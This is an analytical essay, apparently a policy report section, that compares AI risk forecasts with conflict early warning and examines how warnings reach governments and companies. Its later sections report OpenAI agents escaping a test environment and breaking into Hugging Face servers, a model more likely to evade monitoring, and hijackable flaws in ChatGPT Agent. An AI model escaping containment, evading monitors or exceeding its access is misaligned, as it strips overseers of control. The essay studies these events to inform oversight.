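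Uwiano's reports alone cannot show how much violence the responses prevented. Suppose it received 1,000 reports, 5 per cent of the threats would have led to violence without a response, and peace committees dealt with all of them. Counting every calm outcome as a success would give 1,000 prevented incidents, when the true figure was at most 50. A better test would use days when there are more reports than people available to respond. If staff chose at random which of the equally urgent reports to follow up first, researchers could compare what happened in the places that got a visit and those that had to wait.

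The 2007–08 violence was the clearest warning, and it gave Kenya five years to prepare for the next election. The election date was public, so people knew when the next danger would come without needing a model. Elections are therefore among the easiest conflict risks to plan for, since agencies can set aside money and train mediators months ahead without waiting for a forecast to cross a threshold.

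## How do forecasts of AI risk compare with forecasts of conflict as evidence?

Kenya could plan for its 2013 election because the previous one had shown where violence might break out and who might take part. People who forecast a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) have no such earlier case. An AI risk forecast is a stated probability, date or scenario for dangerous AI capabilities or for harm from AI. Forecasts of capabilities, such as next year's best score on a mathematics test, are often easy to check, and several groups now check them. Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check, so the table treats the two separately.

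| | Armed conflict | AI capabilities | Catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 2,112 outbreaks in Mueller and Rauh's data | Years of rising test scores | None |
| Forecasts checked so far | Thousands of country-months | Dozens to a few hundred | Practically none |
| Outcome data | UCDP and ACLED counts | Test scores and revenue, but no agreed measure of general ability | None |
| Usual horizon | One month to four years | Months to decades | To 2100, or no end date |
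| Simple rule to beat | Conflictology, or no change | The trend continues | "It will not happen" |

The second VIEWS contest alone had about 13,700 country-months to score from its test years, plus more than 2,200 from forecasts that teams made in advance.

### Why catastrophe forecasts are hard to check

Wars in countries long at peace are hard to forecast, but an analyst can still count past outbreaks and estimate the risk at about 0.2 per cent a month. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, the analyst first has to choose a comparison. No new technology has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near zero, but many species have died out after a more capable one arrived, which suggests a much higher rate. No data can settle which comparison is right, so two careful people can start from very different numbers.

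Waiting also does little to show which forecast of AI risk is right. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 5 per cent and another at 50 per cent, and both spread the risk evenly over the 74 years from 2027. An observer who starts out thinking they are equally likely to be right, and then sees ten years pass without a catastrophe, should still give the second person a 48 per cent chance of being right. Those ten years would be strong evidence only against someone who had expected a catastrophe within them.

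Some forecasts of AI risk have no deadline. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, they asked how likely AI is to wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. The question gave no date, so no number of years without a catastrophe can prove any answer wrong.

Conflict forecasters argue about UCDP's counts but all score their forecasts against them, while AI forecasters often have to invent an outcome to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a standing panel's forecasts of when more than half of its own members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The panel members were therefore forecasting each other's opinions, even though the institute carefully defined AGI as a commercial system that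 beats 90 per cent of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Definitions also matter more in forecasts of AI than in forecasts of war. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give the full automation of labour the same chance until 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, add that the wording of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They list the lack of resolved forecasts, which are needed to check calibration, among the field's main weaknesses.

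Test scores are firmer, but unlike UCDP's death counts they have a maximum, and a test can measure little further progress once AI systems get close to it. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was new at the end of 2024, the best AI system solved 2 per cent of it. By September 2026 the best score was 94 per cent.

### How the checkable forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier forecasting contests) for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers.

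The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated how well AI would perform. Four of the questions were about AI's results on three written tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

This does not show that the experts understood technology better in general, because they also expected faster progress on climate technology, and that made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

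Simple rules did well here, as they had in the VIEWS contests. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores rose quickly, so the trend rule is the relevant comparison for them.

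Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter. Half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. The respondents' forecasts were nearly right for FrontierMath and for a test of machine-learning research. They were too high for a programming test and too low for a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82. The respondents were furthest off on the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was almost twice what they expected. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did.

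*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the most detailed AI forecast that anyone has graded. It describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming far more capable than people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July 2026, newer data raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

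Both men helped to write the scenario, so they were scoring their own predictions. They published every prediction with its result, so others can check the scoring. The overall score still depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives a mean of 75 per cent or a median of 84 per cent for the same year.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies tended to expect progress too soon, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd also reports his own errors, such as expecting in August 2025 that AI would reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, when it had almost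 reached that score a year later.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result | Gold standard, July 2025 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold standard, July 2025 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Survey of 421 people | Revenue of three AI companies reaches $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
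| *AI 2027* | 85% on a programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Most of the errors are underestimates, but they are not independent. A forecaster who expected slow progress would have underestimated mathematics, programming and revenue for the same reason. Six such errors are therefore weaker evidence than six errors about unrelated wars. Past underestimates also don't mean that the next forecast will be too low, since forecasters can correct themselves. Todd says that he did so by the end of 2025, after noticing that he had expected progress to return to its older, slower trend.

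Hit rates are harder to interpret than these comparisons. The State of AI Report, an annual review, graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Nobody can tell whether that 48 per cent hit rate is good without a probability for each prediction, because safe predictions come true more often than bold ones. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Three of the essay's eight main predictions were on track, one was clearly wrong, and four were still open or too early to grade.

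### Where the forecasts stand now

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times this year. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

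Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their view sharply on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

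Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, on a score that combines many tests. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7).

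Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues mostly assume that the model was wrong, rather than that something unlikely happened, but they could not say with confidence why.

The 1.7 figure is itself uncertain. METR's 95 per cent interval for the overall speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. If the speed-up were 1.1, the same 80 per cent share would put AI's contribution at only 8 per cent. METR also removed from the public version some of the evidence that computing power could not explain the change. Anyone will be able to check the VIEWS forecast for Sudan against the death toll that UCDP eventually publishes, but nobody publishes a count of AI's contribution to research.

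Besides using the 1.7, Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration, and got a date before the end of 2027. When they extended the productivity gains that staff reported, they got mid-2028. The methods rely on much of the same evidence from one company, so their rough agreement adds little evidence.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also objects that the evidence should not have been a surprise, because the companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

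The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts' middle estimate of when was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Because the 2050 estimate is conditional, the experts' overall chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent (half of 80 per cent), and the date by which they think AGI more likely than not is closer to 2057. These last two figures are only approximate because they combine medians.

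Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions, since an AI could replace AI researchers without outperforming lawyers and accountants. Timing explains some more of the gap, because the panel answered six months before METR's report, and its members may have changed their forecasts since. In May, a new Anthropic model could already complete tasks of just over three hours with 80 per cent reliability, close to the 3.4 hours the median expert had expected by the end of December.

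But differing definitions do not fully explain the gap between the forecasts. The panel's definition of AGI is fairly close to the AI Futures Project's second milestone, AI that outdoes top experts at almost everything. The experts' answers imply about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give their milestone at least a 35 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

Sarma and colleagues trace such gaps to three disputes:

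- whether more computing power and data will be enough, or AI needs new methods
- how fast AI will speed up its own development
- how quickly firms and governments will put new abilities to use

Evidence like METR's mainly concerns how fast AI speeds up its own development. It would not persuade someone who accepts rapid progress but expects factories, regulators and office routines to delay its effects until the 2040s. Researchers who build these systems are also divided, based on interviews with 25 of them in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI that designs better AI, which then does the same faster.

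### Current estimates of catastrophe

Estimates of harm vary even more than estimates of dates. The table lists estimates of roughly the same thing, the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Published March 2026 | Median about 50%, mean 50.5% |
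| 241 language models | November 2026 | 10% |

The researchers' mean is three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports the Harvard figures, attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend. People who attend a talk on extinction, like readers of an AI newsletter, are not a representative sample of informed opinion. The organisers had also added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded to the question.

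The language models' agreement is not independent evidence, because they learned from human writing that includes these surveys and the arguments about them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk.

Some specialists put the risk far higher than survey respondents do. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Mowshowitz writes that Christiano thinks AI could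 take over within six to 12 months. Few AI warnings have a horizon as short as a conflict forecast's, but this one can't be scored because it gives no probability. A year without a takeover would count against a forecast of 80 per cent but hardly at all against one of 5 per cent.

### Does accuracy about capabilities carry over to harm?

The 2022 tournament was partly designed to test whether the people who forecast test scores best also agreed about the danger of AI. Such agreement would be a reason to listen to them. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

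Given this result, we cannot for now simply find the best short-term forecasters and adopt their view of catastrophe. The result does not show whether the worried or the calm forecasters are right, because nobody yet knows the outcome. The 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, and many had nothing to do with AI.

A forecast of harm has two parts, and capability tests bear on only one of them:

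P(catastrophe) = P(dangerous capabilities) × P(catastrophe if they arrive)

Suppose one forecaster gives dangerous capabilities a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and a catastrophe a 50 per cent chance if they do, for a total risk of 10 per cent. A second forecaster gives 80 per cent and 1 per cent, for a total of 0.8 per cent. If the capabilities arrive in 2030, the second forecaster made the better forecast of their arrival, but this doesn't show whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe is more accurate. The first forecaster's total should then rise from 10 to 50 per cent, and the second's from 0.8 to 1 per cent.

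The record of forecasts about AI capabilities therefore matters to people whose low estimates of risk assumed slow progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Superforecasters have since been the most mistaken about the speed of AI progress, so some of them should now be more worried. How much more depends on the chance of extinction if dangerous AI is built, and their estimates of that remain untested. For example, if the 0.38 per cent came from a 10 per cent chance of dangerous AI and a 3.8 per cent chance that such AI would cause extinction, certainty that dangerous AI is coming would raise the total only to 3.8 per cent.

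Conflict forecasting gives a reason to expect that AI test scores will predict catastrophe poorly. Mueller and Rauh's conflict-history model was very accurate overall but did hardly better than chance in countries long at peace, even though it was predicting the same kind of event, counted by the same people. Predicting catastrophe from test scores is a larger extrapolation, because catastrophe is a different kind of event and has never happened.

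The closest thing to a scored forecast of danger comes from the survey of 421 people. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and respondents gave a 30 per cent chance that it would raise this rating from "medium" to "high" in 2025. OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much the models could help people without expert training. A similar question about persuasion could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April. The rating describes what a model could help somebody do, not whether anybody has done it, so even this is a forecast of capability. OpenAI also wrote the scale and rated its own products, so the outcome depended on the judgement of a company with an interest in the result.

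*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems built for forecasting now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions and can answer far more questions than a human panel can. Alexander recommends that researchers next study how accuracy falls on unusual questions. They could measure how quickly it falls as questions become less familiar. But researchers can only test the systems on questions whose answers are known, so even a good result would not show how accurately they forecast catastrophes.

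More questions from the 2022 tournament will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the result will come about three years too late to help people decide whose warning to trust.

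## How do AI risk forecasts reach decision-makers, and what would help?

Officials who make decisions about AI before 2030 will have to do so without knowing which forecasters are right. They already receive warnings from published scenarios, expert reports, public statements, outside evaluators, government testing institutes and company staff. Unlike the warnings from a conflict early warning system, most of these are not regular estimates sent to a known recipient, so it is hard to trace what any one of them changed.

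### A scenario that reached the Vice President

*AI 2027* is the best-documented case of an AI risk forecast reaching a decision-maker. In May 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, according to the interview excerpt in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*.

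One commentator concluded that the scenario completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously. Other readers were encouraged that he did not reject the idea outright, since Washington has long seen new technology as a contest with China. Nobody recorded what Vance thought before he read the scenario, so the interview cannot show whether it changed his mind.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI 2027* that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything. Meyer and colleagues' standard for conflict warnings calls for a claim about action, which *AI 2027* left out. The group added one in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan that depends on a deal between the major powers to delay until 2040 superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that it was still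 good to recommend the right policy to an audience that would probably not listen.

On 30 September, Kokotajlo asked the US Senate for two measures that need no treaty (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026). He asked for much more transparency about AI companies, and for the government to cut the share of their computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research from about half to, for example, 10 per cent. He suggested checking whether the companies had really slowed down by looking for a downward bend in the trend towards automated AI research. Neither measure has become law.

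### Expert reports and public statements

Governments created a more official channel after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Thirty countries backed the International AI Safety Report, in which a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarises the evidence without recommending policies. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration there. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, while Britain objected partly because the declaration included too little on security. No decision at the summit can be traced to the report.

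The evidence from California is better. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. That September Newsom signed SB 53, which contains all three. The bill's sponsor, whose earlier bill Newsom had vetoed, also had a political reason to follow advice the governor had asked for.

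Personal warnings have mostly been followed by hearings and bills. In September 2026, lawmakers demanded action after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (*AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030*, International Business Times, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders called a private briefing with three prominent experts for 16 September (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). A week later he presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal AI department (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A bill of that scope takes more than a week to write, so neither the resignation nor the briefing is likely to have caused it.

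### Evaluators and testing institutes

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board.

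According to Kokotajlo, METR could examine only one of several incidents and had six days on site. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) then called OpenAI's answers insufficient on 2 September and complained that the company had not released its logs. A week later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why OpenAI had released its Astra model while acknowledging that it would be harder to monitor and more likely to evade monitoring.

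Government testing institutes have produced clearer results on a smaller scale. Britain founded its institute in 2023. In 2025 the US equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the user's session. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

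There is strong evidence that the warning led to the repair, because both organisations described the same flaws and the same repair. The repair was cheap and the people warned could make it on their own, as with the tax reminder letters that Brazilian mayors adopted. It also protected OpenAI's customers. A forecast of losing control of AI in 2028 does not identify a comparable flaw that a company could fix.

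### The White House accord

The largest government response so far came on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up these terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the agreed steps.

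In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vance, who has read *AI 2027*, is a member and so now helps to oversee AI policy. AI companies have since agreed to hire safety auditors by 31 December and to take other steps in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

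The Hugging Face attack and public anxiety probably did more than forecasts to bring this about. Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting as an effort to address Americans' fears about AI, and it came two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Conflict early warning grew in the same way, with funding that arrived after the genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia. Earlier forecasts may still have helped officials understand the attack when it came, but nobody has tested that.

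### Who sets the trigger?

The flood trigger in Bangladesh worked because the World Food Programme did not control the river or run the gauge, and the money was ready before the forecast. AI companies have their own triggers. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first company framework that named dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

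Governments have built on these frameworks without setting the thresholds themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for a company earning $65 billion a year.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by requiring companies that sign it to decide in advance what level of severe risk is acceptable and not to proceed above it. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. Fines under the Act can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $2 billion for the same company. Even so, each company proposes its own limit and does most of the measuring itself.

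The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, AI progress doubles in speed, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

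METR estimates the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9, just below the threshold of 2, but the uncertainty interval extends well above 2. An analyst could therefore honestly argue either that Anthropic has crossed the threshold or that it has not. METR's measure may also differ from the one Anthropic would use. Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to stronger security, closer monitoring of its internal AI work and a risk report reviewed by an outsider, but not to a pause.

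### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses while others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the company that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also justified the updated policy by saying that governments had turned towards competitiveness and that safety had little traction at the federal level.

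Williams and Freund report another reason, which applies to triggers in general. Crossing a threshold could force an expensive safeguard or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. The old rule could therefore have made the risk look smaller than it was.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first. They argue that a company that paused would have given a credible signal of serious danger, while a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies continuing will not get the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own rules, and they think Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to campaign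 harder for regulation.

Williams and Freund became more positive about the new policy after studying the details. From the second version of the old policy, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. The promise was already conditional, though Anthropic did not correct people who thought otherwise. The new policy keeps existing safeguards, adds a public list of safety goals, and requires a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, although it still relies largely on what the company reports about itself.

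Companies have an incentive to measure leniently, but this alone does not justify dropping the trigger, because someone else could do the measuring. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist for broad outside review. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create them by promising to use them. The White House accord may now help create them, since six large companies need auditors by the end of the year.

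### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). On 9 October the company called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

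The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

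Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about information while doing safety work, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more strictly because of whom the researchers were talking to. OpenAI has not said what information they shared. Outsiders would need to know that, or how the company treated similar breaches by other staff, to tell which motive mattered more. The researchers also fear that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement, which could happen even if the company's account is accurate.

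In a similar dispute in 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, said OpenAI fired him after he raised security concerns with its board. The company said those concerns were not the reason. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for a "right to warn", including anonymous channels and an end to agreements that forbid criticism.

SB 53 has since made some of these protections law. It forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR. Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them, so this gap matters even if closing it would not have changed the outcome for these three.

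### Which failure fits best?

Conflict warnings fail because decision-makers do not hear them, do not believe them, cannot act on them or do not want to. All four problems also occur in the AI cases, but in different proportions.

| Case | Main failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of rogue agents, May 2026 (OpenAI) | Not heard, or not understood | An internal team saw an agent on a message board, and OpenAI missed the wider activity |
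| A possible pause, 2025 (US government) | Unable to act alone, by its own account | Vance's answer about China |
| The promise to pause, 2026 (Anthropic) | Unable to act alone, by its own account | The company's argument about its competitors |
| The release of Astra, 2026 (OpenAI) | Possibly unwilling to wait | Blumenthal's office says the company knew the model would be harder to monitor |
| Binding limits, September 2026 (Trump) | Unwilling, perhaps with some disbelief | He promised never to "stifle" the technology |

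Most of the powerful people involved have heard the warnings, and several say they believe them. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Trump left the task to the companies. Vance pointed to China, and the United States and China agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump then said of working more closely with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

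Each of them can therefore truthfully say that acting alone would achieve little. The will to make joint action possible is missing, and the US government is better placed to supply it than any single company. Unwillingness thus seems the best general description, although it often takes the form of inability, as when Britain's Sudan team had too few staff to protect civilians.

When decision-makers do not act on forecasts of AI risk, it is harder than in most of the conflict cases to rule out that they disbelieve the forecasts. Powell called the killings in Darfur genocide, so his government clearly believed it was happening. Estimates of catastrophe from AI run from less than 1 per cent to the more than 90 per cent given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and a president who favours the low end is not ignoring an established fact. Checking whether governments protected their own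 people does not help much either. A company that keeps building AI may think the danger is small, or may think it is large and want its own model in the lead when it comes.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In conflict early warning, the forecaster, the official and the armed group are usually different people, but with AI one person can have all three roles. Dario Amodei has called for a slowdown, signed the accord and leads Anthropic, one of the companies whose race he warns about. His warnings may carry weight because they seem to go against his interests, but they can also sound like advertising for a powerful product or a request for rules that smaller rivals could not afford.

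An AI company can act on a warning the same day by delaying its own model, whereas VIEWS cannot stop the wars it forecasts. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted a model's rollout on 28 September over safety concerns. But a company that delays a model loses revenue, while a UN official who ignored the warnings about El Fasher had no financial stake in the outcome. The company also holds most of the evidence that others would need to judge its decision.

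The public has also heard the AI warnings. *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (Novaknown, 2026) cites, at third hand, a poll in which 68 per cent of respondents backed a bill to slow AI down. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a new public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Few voters follow conflict forecasts for places like North Darfur, so advocates can use public pressure more readily on AI than on most wars. Public awareness also makes another general warning about AI less useful, because it would tell people little they have not already heard.

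### The case against acting, and the reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a precise figure gives an opinion more authority than it deserves when there are no past cases or tested theory to base it on. They have since argued that strict control of AI would concentrate power in a few companies and governments and leave society more fragile.

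Acting on warnings also has drawbacks. Slowing AI development would delay useful medicines and other products, and a country that slowed alone might fall behind. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, said that regulating AI the way the US regulates drugs would upend Trump's pro-growth policy, according to an article republished by Sarkariforms. False alarms can also reduce trust. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

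Sceptics can also object to the decision rule itself. If the harm is human extinction, the expected loss is so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice to prevent it. The same reasoning can lead one person to conclude that the United States must stop developing advanced AI and another to conclude that it must race to build it before China does.

The usual reply is that cheap, reversible steps don't require an exact probability. Incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protection cost little compared with a pause, and they produce evidence that could prove the sceptics right. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour gathering better evidence. Waiting is also risky, because rules take years to write and the most worried forecasters expect dangerous systems much sooner. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action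 may prove unnecessary but late action may come after the harm.

That reply does not settle the argument over expensive steps, because their value depends as much on the share of harm they prevent as on the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a pause would cost each of six companies 1 unit. If one company pauses alone and prevents 1 per cent of the harm, the pause breaks even only if catastrophe is certain. If all six pause and together prevent 60 per cent, the pause is worthwhile when the risk is above 10 per cent. A sceptic who puts the risk at 5 per cent would still refuse, but a small disagreement about whether other companies will join can affect the decision more than a large disagreement about the risk.

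### What could help

Several lessons from conflict warning carry over. A warning is more useful when it includes something its recipient has the power to do, as the warning about security flaws in ChatGPT Agent did and *AI 2027* did not. Thresholds also work better when someone without a stake in the result checks whether they have been crossed. Governments could require a named official to respond in writing when an evaluator reports that a company has crossed one. The official could still reject the warning, but the record would later show whether anyone had heard it and, if they rejected it, why.

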